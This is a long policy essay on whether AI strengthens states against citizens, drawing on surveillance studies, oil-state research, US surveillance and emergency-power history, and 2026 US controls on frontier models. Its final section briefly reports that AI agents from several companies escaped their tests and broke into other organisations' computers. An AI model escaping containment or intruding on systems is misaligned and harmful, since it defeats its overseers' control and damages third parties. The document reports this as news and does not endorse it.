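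Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This bears directly on the claim that AI reduces a ruler's need for people, since patrol officers may sympathise with a crowd. Within two years of their first contract in a place with recent unrest, the companies that sold the technology had released about ten more software products, a 49 percent increase, and their chance of exporting had tripled.

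One weakness of the study is that it counts unrest from news reports in a country that censors news. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have mostly left local unrest alone and that their counts are close to those of Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster. Another weakness is that nobody assigned the technology at random, so places that bought more of it may have differed in ways that the checks missed. The economists do not think that China's stability rests mainly on AI, and after years of such purchases, crowds still protested against Covid controls in November 2022. The study is good evidence that AI makes protest somewhat less likely in a state that already represses it, but it offers no evidence on whether AI would turn a democracy into such a state.

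### Oil wealth as a precedent

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already need their citizens less than others do because oil funds them. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He proposed three explanations and found at least limited support for each. A government with oil money can tax lightly and spend generously, so people demand less of a say. It can also pay for stronger security forces. And growth from oil does not bring the social changes, such as more education and new kinds of work, that tend to produce democracy. Each explanation has a counterpart in the arguments about AI, which could also supply revenue, surveillance and growth without workers.

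Critics reply that countries with oil differ from other countries in many ways. The Gulf monarchies, for example, were autocratic before anyone drilled there. A fairer test is to follow each country over a long period and see whether it became less democratic as its oil income grew. Critics who have done this with data going back to the nineteenth century find no general tendency for countries to do so, and some of their results suggest the opposite. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it.

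In Dunning's explanation, a state with oil money can pay for schools and pensions without taxing the rich, so the rich have less to fear from voters. AI could have the same effect if the public owned a large part of the income from it. If a few private owners received that income, every public service would depend on taxing them, and they would have more reason to resist democracy than factory owners had.

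A narrower claim has held up better. Ross's *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a later review of the research, concluded that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. By analogy, AI should worry people more in dictatorships than in established democracies. Drago and Laine accept much of this. They cite research that found most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil.

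Drago and Laine borrow a comparison of two dictatorships from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money, the rate fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog found that rulers who faced a credible threat of revolt were the ones who built welfare states. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove this incentive, because a government with good surveillance and cheap armed drones has less reason to fear a revolt. The results from China give their view some support, though a government that can reduce protests by a quarter still has to worry about the remaining protests.

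The analogy could understate or overstate AI's effect. Oil states still need human soldiers and clerks, and oil runs out, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to develop other industries. AI that replaced people everywhere would remove both limits. But if AI mostly makes workers more productive, governments will go on taxing wages, and the comparison fails.

### Voters whose work the state does not need

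Citizens of rich democracies have already lost some of the leverage in question. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither country then took away anyone's vote. Retired people do little paid work and usually receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians court them because they vote. These examples suggest that votes give people some power even when their labour is worth little to the government.

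Historical studies of democratic breakdown are also fairly reassuring. *Why Democracies Survive* draws on evidence from 1920 to 2019 and finds that wealth and party competition have kept democracies going, and that democracies whose standards eroded have more often survived than collapsed. *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) estimates that the risk of breakdown in the United States is extremely low, far lower than it was in any democracy that has failed.

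All this evidence comes from a time when governments needed most of their citizens. A pessimist can answer that pensioners keep their influence only because they live among workers who expect to retire, and that nobody has yet seen a democracy in which hardly anyone's work mattered. The finding about wealth may be the hardest to apply to an economy that relies on AI. Countries used to become rich by educating their people and putting them to work, but AI could make a country rich without an educated population, as oil has done in some countries.

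### AI in citizens' hands

Citizens can use AI too. Bullock and colleagues point to Community Notes, whose published code favours corrections that users on opposing political sides find helpful. They imagine personal AI agents that negotiate for people and help them deal with complicated organisations, and public consultations that take in comments from millions of people. Cheap help with legal documents might matter most, because many people who could challenge an official decision cannot afford a lawyer.

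Cases from 2025 and 2026 show both the promise and the problems of using AI to identify state agents. In August 2025 Politico reported that an activist in the Netherlands and a group of volunteers had used AI to reconstruct the faces of masked American immigration officers from video, and had named at least 20 of them with the help of a face search engine. In January 2026, after an immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, people shared AI-made pictures that seemed to show him without his mask. Some then accused the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, who had nothing to do with the shooting. AI tools invent the hidden part of a face, and a wrongly accused person has no procedure for appeal.

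The record in court is also mixed. NBC News reported in October 2025 on a tenant in Long Beach, California, who used ChatGPT to help overturn an eviction notice. But by the end of that year the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred court decisions about filings with false AI-generated material, such as nonexistent precedents. Many of the filings came from people without lawyers. Better models should make fewer such mistakes. But judges' time is limited, so if everyone can sue cheaply, cases will take longer, and delay often benefits the government.

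Auditing the state depends on what the state publishes. In 2016 Brazilian volunteers built Rosie, a program that flags suspicious expense claims by members of Brazil's Congress. It could do this because Congress publishes the claims. Citizens can't use AI to check the assessments that the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing.

People may hardly need AI to organise protests. In September 2025, young Nepalis forced their prime minister to resign within days of the government blocking dozens of social media platforms. They then used Discord, an ordinary chat service, to debate who should lead an interim government. Dozens of people died in the unrest. Recruiting and informing people was already quick and easy, and AI does not help with the dangerous part, which was standing in front of armed police.

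None of these cases has a design comparable to the Chinese study's, so it is unclear how much AI has added to citizens' power overall. Access is also a problem because most people reach the best models through a few companies. The Commerce Department's June order, for example, cut off every user of Fable 5 at once. Models that people run on their own computers avoid this problem but are usually weaker than the newest ones. Oversight powers can therefore tilt the balance toward the state even if officials use them only for safety, unless the rules guarantee access to groups the government has no reason to favor, such as opposition parties and newspapers.

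### The dispute in the model's terms

None of these writers uses Acemoglu and Robinson's equations, so what follows is an inference from the model, not a result any of them reports. Their claims correspond to different changes in the model.

A police force that installs facial recognition raises the state's capacity all at once, as the new power did in the earlier numerical example. That power crushed the poorly organised society but not the better organised one.

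Automated officials and inexpensive monitoring reduce the marginal cost of building more capacity. Suppose that, in the same example, AI cuts the elite's marginal cost to a third and leaves society's unchanged, with society starting at 0.2 and the state at 0.5. With equal costs, both rose to 1. With the elite's lower cost, the state's initial rate of change is 3 × 0.79 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 2.07, against 0.39 for society. Society climbs to about 0.25, falls too far behind for further effort to be worthwhile, and then decays to zero. The state settles at about 0.80, above the 0.63 of the earlier despotic state, because the lower cost makes more capacity worth maintaining for the elite even without a rival.

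If AI cuts both sides' costs to a third, society's first rate of change is about 1.97, and both again reach 1. People who disagree about whether AI will strengthen citizens or the state therefore disagree about whose costs it will cut more. A society that starts at 0.5 survives however far the state's cost of investing falls. The state's capacity cannot exceed 1, so the gap between them never passes 0.5, and at that gap society still gains by investing. This result depends on the ceiling of 1, which AI might raise for the state.

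The argument about workers and taxpayers fits only the version of the model in which capacity makes the country richer. In that version, a ruler who crushes society has less income to win. If AI produces the income without society's help, the ruler loses less by crushing society and has less material reason to regret a weak public. Acemoglu and Robinson expect despotic states to fall behind free ones today, but with such AI that might no longer happen.

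Each of these changes should have different effects. If AI suddenly increases the state's capacity, protests should become rarer soon after the state buys a system, as they did in China. If capacity is getting cheaper, the state's reach should grow while its staff shrinks, and the fall in Chinese police hiring is a small sign of this. If rulers are ceasing to need productive citizens, the share of public revenue that comes from wages should fall. The remedies differ too. Legislators can respond to a sudden increase in capacity by banning or limiting a particular system. If the problem is cheaper capacity, they would do better to fund tools, lawyers and auditors for citizens. If the problem is revenue, the ownership and taxation of AI companies matter most, and an AI safety regulator controls neither.

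## Do governments give back powers taken for safety or security?

Past cases can test Higgs's ratchet, but the result depends on whether a government's powers after a crisis are compared with those it held during the crisis or before it. A government that takes ten powers in a war and drops seven afterwards has given up most of what it took, but still has three it lacked before. American control of atomic energy, American surveillance and the Covid-19 emergencies can all be compared with what came before, and they ended differently.

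### Atomic energy

Atomic energy is the closest precedent for a state trying to steer a whole technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned all the fissionable material in the United States and the plants that made it. No company could own a reactor. The Act also automatically made information about making nuclear weapons or fuel, or using that fuel to produce power, "restricted data" from the moment somebody thought of it, unless the Commission chose to release it. Congress wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada early that year made members keener on secrecy.

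Because the public could see so little, Congress set up an unusually strong watchdog, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. The law required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal judged it probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

The committee mostly used this power to push for more bombs and reactors. In 1949 its chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, lobbied President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, against the advice of the Commission's scientific advisers. In 1953 its former staff director, William Borden, wrote to the FBI that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led those advisers, was probably a Soviet agent. The Commission stripped Oppenheimer of his security clearance the next year. The Energy Department annulled that decision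 in 2022 because the process had been unfair.

Secrecy also hid abuse. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the bomb project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, nearly all without their informed consent. In April 1947 a Commission official instructed colleagues to keep documents about human experiments secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The reporter Eileen Welsome published the patients' names in 1993, and a presidential committee then reviewed the files.

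The government gave up its monopoly fairly quickly, because companies wanted to build reactors and officials wanted them to. A new Act in 1954 let companies own reactors under licence, and from 1964 they could own the fuel. But the Commission now had to both promote nuclear power and judge whether each plant was safe. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission had made a mockery of a new environmental law. Scientists outside the Commission, and some inside it, challenged its assurances about emergency cooling systems. Congress split the Commission in 1974, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion to an energy research agency, and abolished the Joint Committee three years later.

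The automatic secrecy rule is still law. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author said he had used only unclassified sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the rule is constitutional.

Industry therefore got what it wanted from the state in eight years, while people who wanted a regulator with no stake in selling reactors waited 28. AI oversight has the same conflict of interest. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business, and the EU's AI Office both promotes and regulates AI.

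### Surveillance before and after 1978

During the Second World War, military censors read the international telegrams that passed through American companies. When censorship ended in 1945, the army persuaded the three main companies to keep handing over copies, though no law provided for this. The NSA later took over the programme, known as Shamrock, and by the 1970s its analysts were picking out about 150,000 messages a month to read. The government had kept a wartime power after both the war and the law authorising it had ended.

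Few people outside the agencies and the companies knew about the surveillance. The exposure of domestic surveillance began in 1971, when burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania and mailed them to newspapers. In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans. The Senate then set up an investigative committee under Frank Church, which found that the FBI had tried to wreck the lives of political activists, including Martin Luther King. The NSA closed Shamrock in May 1975, while the committee was investigating.

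Presidents had claimed a right to wiretap for national security without asking a judge. In 1978, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which generally required officials to show a special court probable cause to believe that a target was a foreign power or its agent. The court sits in secret and normally hears only the government. Even so, the government ended up with less legal power than it had claimed before the crisis, which the ratchet theory does not predict.

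The attacks of September 2001 reversed much of this. The NSA began collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, showing who called whom, when and for how long. At first it relied on the president's authority alone. From 2006 the surveillance court approved the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which covered records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Section 215 had an expiry date, but Congress renewed it in 2010 and 2011, when many members did not know what the NSA was using it for. In March 2013 a senator asked the intelligence director, James Clapper, in public whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no, then added "not wittingly".

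Three months later Edward Snowden leaked the court order. A federal watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. Section 215 expired on 1 June, and on 2 June Congress passed a law that left the records with the phone companies and required the government to request them using specific search terms. The NSA stopped using this narrower programme in 2019, and the authority for it lapsed in 2020. The expiry date mattered in 2015 because opponents by then knew about the programme, whereas the same kind of date had achieved nothing in 2011, before the leak.

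### Section 702 and the vote of 2026

Congress added Section 702 to FISA in 2008. It let agencies make American companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (Michigan Public, 2026). Messages that Americans send to a target go into the same database, and the FBI can search it for those Americans' messages without a warrant.

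Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* describes a surveillance court opinion from April 2022, unsealed a year later, that documented more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. FBI staff had looked up people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The opinion became public through the official process, which is an improvement on 2013, when the public learned of surveillance through a leak. But the searches were still old by the time voters heard of them.

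In 2024 a proposal to require a warrant failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 vote, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026). Congress renewed the law for two years with smaller reforms. FBI staff must now record a reason and get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before a search for an American, and the Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days.

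The official count of FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to the government fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. More than half of the fall came before the 2024 law, so the law cannot fully explain it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) says the number "slightly increased" in 2025, although it rose by 34 percent. Congress and the court had restricted what the FBI could do with the data, but the agencies went on collecting more of it, and the number of foreign targets grew from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025.

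These counts are imprecise. The FBI counts distinct search terms, so fifty searches for one email address count once, while a person with ten phone numbers and addresses can count ten times. If one term in a batch of fifty belongs to an American, the FBI counts all fifty. A more serious problem is that some searches may not have been counted at all. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, citing press reports, says that in March 2026 the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approval and records. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that such searches never entered the yearly count. If so, some of the reported fall may not be real. Outsiders cannot tell, because the government missed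 the legal deadline of 13 September for publishing the ruling or a summary, and had published neither by late October.

When Section 702 came up for renewal in April 2026, House Republican leaders tried to pass a five-year extension and then an 18-month one, but both failed. Congress instead passed a ten-day extension and then a 45-day one, which the House approved by 261 votes to 111, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). On 11 June the House rejected a further three-week extension by 218 votes to 198. Democrats refused to extend the power while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting director of national intelligence, and 19 Republicans voted no because the bill had no warrant requirement. Section 702 expired the next day.

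Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed because the surveillance court had approved a year of it in March, and such approvals stay in force until they expire, as Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant rule, says the approval expires in March 2027. Jay Clayton, the new intelligence director, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial drop in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* Two senior Republican senators had already asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap.

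Supporters of renewing Section 702 now want to put the renewal in the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. More than 25 civil society groups objected that members would never get a proper debate or vote on the warrant question. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that negotiators had not decided as of 18 November. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, urged Republicans to settle before January because a Democratic Congress would pass "a very different 702". The expiry date has therefore given critics leverage, though it has not yet stopped any surveillance.

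### Covid-19 emergencies

Emergency declarations are easier to study than secret programmes because governments announce them. In early 2020 about half the world's governments declared an emergency over the pandemic within four months. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) counted 99 declarations by 10 May and concluded that what governments stood to gain or lose politically largely explained them, more than concern for public health did. Many governments also used the pandemic as a pretext for restricting the press. Others ruled by decree without declaring an emergency. India imposed a strict national lockdown without a declaration or the involvement of parliament, so a count of formal emergencies misses some of the harshest measures.

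The fullest data on abuse come from V-Dem, the project whose ratings Songhori used. In *Pandemic Backsliding*, Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) followed 144 countries from March 2020 to June 2021. They scored each country every quarter for seven kinds of violation, such as discrimination, abusive policing, limits on parliament and emergency measures with no end date.

| Violations | April–June 2020 | July–September 2020 | April–June 2021 |
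|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 21 | 34 |
| Minor | 31 | 56 | 49 |
| Moderate | 59 | 43 | 42 |
| Major | 37 | 24 | 19 |

Most of the improvement in the worst group came in the first summer. Over the next nine months, the number of major violators fell only from 24 to 19. Kolvani and colleagues also warned that many countries still had measures with no declared time limit. The share was 35.4 percent in January 2021, according to New Statesman (2021).

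Courts restrained governments in some poor countries. In Lesotho the High Court ruled that the prime minister had unlawfully shut down parliament, and parliament went back to work. Malawi's courts stopped a lockdown that had bypassed the legislature. In El Salvador judges ruled three times against President Nayib Bukele over arbitrary detentions. He ignored the rulings, and in May 2021 he engineered the removal of judges who had ruled against him. The following year he obtained a new state of emergency over gang violence. It lasts only 30 days at a time, but the legislature had renewed it more than forty times by the end of 2025.

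International IDEA's *Pandemic states of emergency* (2022) counted as many as 93 active emergencies in March 2020 and an average of 51 after July 2020, even though later waves brought far more cases. Governments had learned to manage with fewer exceptional powers, or had written those powers into ordinary law. These counts don't show repeated renewals, and some countries were on their third or fourth emergency by the Omicron wave.

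These figures end while the virus was still spreading, so they cannot show on their own whether governments gave the powers back. Most of the formal emergencies eventually ended. Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers expired on time in March 2022. But ministers had imposed the lockdowns in England mainly under a 1984 public health act, which had no such limit and remains in force. Hungary's government ended its pandemic emergency in 2022 and immediately declared another over the war in Ukraine. Pennsylvania's governor, by contrast, came out of the pandemic with less power than before, because voters amended the state constitution in May 2021 so that a governor's emergency ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it.

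### What decides how fast a country recovers

Nine out of ten constitutions have an emergency clause, and at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *State of Emergency*. A chapter of that book, *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024), examines 850 emergencies and measures how long each country took to regain its earlier quality of institutions and civil liberties. A fair share recovered very quickly. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more extra power, and in some countries the old level may never return in practice. This is evidence against a universal ratchet and for a conditional one, in which the size of the power affects how much of it stays.

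In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful, about one in seven. They counted an emergency as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, exceeded the powers the emergency allowed, or kept it going past the constitutional maximum. Autocracies were more likely to break these rules, as were governments facing political turmoil rather than a natural disaster.

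The pattern reversed during the pandemic. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk of them. One possible reason is that democratic governments have legal limits to overstep, while a dictator can lock people in without breaking any rule that binds him. This is only a guess, but it fits International IDEA's finding that authoritarian regimes were less likely to declare an emergency. Whatever the reason, democracy and good courts were not enough to keep frightened governments acting in a hurry within their emergency powers.

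*When Democracy has a Fever*, a study of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, found that they were 59 percent more likely to erode in connection with a state of emergency. It describes emergencies as both a symptom of erosion and a cause of further erosion, since leaders who already want more power have a reason to declare one. Most emergencies still end harmlessly, but the few that do not account for a good deal of the damage.

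Bjørnskov and Voigt also found that, after natural disasters of similar severity, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers. This does not prove that the powers caused the additional deaths, because badly governed countries may write more generous emergency clauses. But it weakens the assumption that officials with more power will use it to protect people.

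### Four conditions for reversal

| Power | Expiry date | How abuse or doubts came out | Who acted | Did the emergency end? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monopoly on reactors and fuel | No | No scandal; companies wanted to enter | Congress | No | Ended by 1964 |
| Nuclear secrecy | No | Reporters, decades later | Nobody has repealed it | The Cold War did | Still law |
| Telegram interception | No | Thieves, journalists, Senate inquiry | NSA, under pressure | The war did, in 1945 | Ended 1975 |
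| Bulk phone records | Yes | A leak | Court and Congress | No | Ended 2015 |
| Section 702 | Yes | Court opinions | Congress, in part | No | More targets, fewer FBI searches |
| Covid-19 emergencies | In most countries | Mostly visible from the start | Courts and parliaments | Yes | Most ended |

An expiry date, often called a sunset clause, forces legislators to vote for a power again if they want to keep it. Critics then need only block a renewal, rather than assemble a majority to end the power and, in the United States, also get past a presidential veto. But renewal can become a habit. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an American national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year since, and more than forty emergencies are in force.

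Export controls are an even more relevant warning for AI, because the Commerce Department used them against Anthropic in June. When the old export control law expired in 2001, President George W. Bush declared an emergency to keep the controls in force. He and his successors renewed it every year until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018. A sunset clause ends a power only if the government can't continue it under another authority, which is why the senators' request for an executive order on surveillance matters.

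Exposure appears to have done more than expiry dates to end these powers. Burglars, reporters and a contractor exposed most of the secret American abuses, usually years after they began. The table necessarily omits programmes that are still secret, and exposure is one of the things that ends such programmes, so the known cases probably make governments look better at giving power back than they are.

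The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and the Church Committee both had access to secrets and power over budgets or laws. In Bovens's terms, both were forums that could ask questions. The Church Committee had no stake in the programmes it investigated, and it published its findings, so the public could judge the answers. The Joint Committee shared the Atomic Energy Commission's secrets and ambitions, and left the public unable to do so.

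Governments are more likely to give back emergency powers when the crisis ends, because the argument for those powers ends with it. People could see Covid wards emptying. But the Cold War lasted more than forty years and terrorism has no definite end, so officials could always say that the danger remained.

### How AI oversight compares

AI oversight in the United States lacks most of these conditions. Executive orders such as President Trump's June order normally stay in force until a president revokes them, and export controls are permanent. New laws could include expiry dates, and some bills in Congress deal with renewal. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate it periodically but does not expire.

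The public is more likely to learn about some uses of these powers than others. Anthropic made the June directive public because it was losing customers and had nothing to gain from silence. A company on a list of trusted partners has reason to stay quiet. The NSA's test for covered models is classified, and the administration stopped CAISI from publishing. A quiet bargain between officials and a favoured developer would therefore look a lot like Shamrock, in which the companies cooperated for thirty years.

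A restriction on one model can end when defenders have fixed the flaws the model finds or when everyone can get an equivalent elsewhere. The controls on Fable 5 ended within weeks. But each more capable model renews the general reason for oversight, as each new Soviet weapon did. On this evidence, officials will probably lift most individual restrictions but keep the offices, secrecy and legal powers that let them impose new ones.

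Several findings would change that verdict. The current surveillance approval runs out in March 2027. If Congress refuses to renew Section 702 and the agencies stop, without an executive order in its place, an expiry date will have ended a power that the government considers vital while the threat continues. If the hidden court ruling describes many unlogged searches, the fall in the FBI's figures will look much less like a reform. A survey of sunset clauses in ordinary safety laws would also help, since the famous cases are mostly about spying and war. If legislatures regularly let such powers lapse without a leak, a new AI law with a firm end date would deserve more trust than the American record suggests.

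## How state and society answered each other in the United States in 2026

The American surveillance cases took years or decades, while the federal government's dealings with AI companies went through several rounds in the second half of 2026 alone. Officials took powers over frontier models, used them and gave some of them back, while companies, customers, state governments, campaigners and reporters responded. In a Red Queen effect, people outside the state gain lasting ways to control officials as officials gain power. Much of the response in 2026 instead aimed to get governments to control the companies.

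### An executive order without licences

Industry was the first to respond to President Trump's order on frontier models. He had planned to sign it on 21 May, but *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he postponed the signing after calls from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The draft would have given officials up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows 30 days.

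Executive Order 14409 was the state's cautious first move. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mainly with models that are good at hacking. It offered developers the voluntary 30-day review and a part in choosing trusted partners, and it gave several agencies 60 days to design the classified benchmark and set its threshold. The director of the NSA has the final say on which models have crossed the threshold, after consulting other officials, and a developer can ask about a model still in development.

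The order also has a clause on mandatory licensing, but it only stops officials from using the section on frontier models as authority to create a licence. They can still use other laws, because the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. A company could not sue under the clause, since the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

### The Fable 5 controls

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those other laws against Anthropic. Its letter of 12 June required a licence before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, because the department informs a single company that a particular activity needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that officials have fairly regularly sent such letters to exporters of chips and chip-making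 equipment about particular customers in China, and do not publish them.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when it finds an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

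Both grounds were legally doubtful. If the department was controlling the model itself, this was the first time it had treated a model, and not just its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department also counted remote use of the model as an export, although it had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it. Nobody had previously used the military intelligence rule to cover every foreign person in every country. The government's case was stronger on the facts, since Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some basis for fearing foreign military intelligence.

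Anthropic complied with the order the same day and published its objections. It complained about the process and warned that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. On 23 June, eleven days after the order, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers.

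The government then backed down in two steps. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence for Mythos 5. Four days later it withdrew the controls on both models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "a license is no longer required" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). The withdrawal came with conditions. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the option of bringing the controls back. On the same day, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, so the administration had not concluded that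 the danger was over.

Legion dropped its suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the firm that represented it. American courts can sometimes hear a dispute that has already ended if it is likely to recur and would always end before a court could fully hear it. Because Legion withdrew, no judge had to consider whether this dispute qualified or whether using a model from abroad is an export, and the department can make the same claim again. Anthropic got its products back, but it has commitments to the government that cover models it has not yet built.

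### OpenAI waits for two weeks

Under de facto licensing, the law leaves developers free to release a model, but in practice they wait for official consent. The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the clearest American example so far. On 25 June, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", in a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The next day about 20 companies got the model, all approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI objected publicly that such a process kept the best tools from cyber defenders, among others, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. The limits ended around 7 July, and Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest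 model yet' after delay*, gives 9 July as the date for the general release.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company did not need one. This was legally correct, because there was no order and no penalty. OpenAI had also been briefing officials for about a month and expected that it might have to stagger the release. Its cooperation began before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, so fear of a similar letter cannot fully explain it. But OpenAI held back a finished product against its own stated preference and released it only after officials had finished their tests. It had just watched Anthropic lose two models overnight, which gave it good reason not to refuse. A refusal would be the real test of whether developers need approval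 in practice, but no large developer is known to have refused.

The episode also divided the president's supporters. Sacks warned that the administration was departing "at our peril" from its own strategy of winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). He had helped delay the order in May, and in June he objected publicly. This pressure on the government came from an investor who had recently been a senior official.

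### Who chooses the trusted partners

On 17 July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the White House had begun to decide which companies and other organisations could use the newest models (reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the members of their own early-access programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. According to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026), the government must now approve both lists through a new programme called Gold Eagle.

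The White House disputed this. An official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases, and that companies take part in government tests voluntarily and decide when and how widely to release a model, according to Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*. This denial mostly addressed whether and when a company releases a model, while CNBC's sources had described who gets early access. The June order openly lets officials help select early partners, so the dispute is about who decides when a company and an official disagree over a partner. The GPT-5.6 preview suggests that the official does, since the government approved every participant.

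Companies had trouble finding out how to get on the list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America. The order gave officials until 1 August to write the framework for voluntary reviews (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Semafor reported that they finished on time but would not comment on whether they would publish it.

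In September the White House's cyber office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. A senior American official said Washington wanted to secure American systems first. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, though the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Giving American defenders a short head start is a reasonable aim, but the request also delayed evidence from one of the world's best-funded government testers, which the White House does not control.

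### The companies promise to police themselves

Over the summer, agents from several AI companies escaped their tests and broke into other organisations' computers. The argument then shifted from what officials had done to companies towards what companies had let their models do. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his new name for AI, with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The accord was as much the companies' initiative as the state's.

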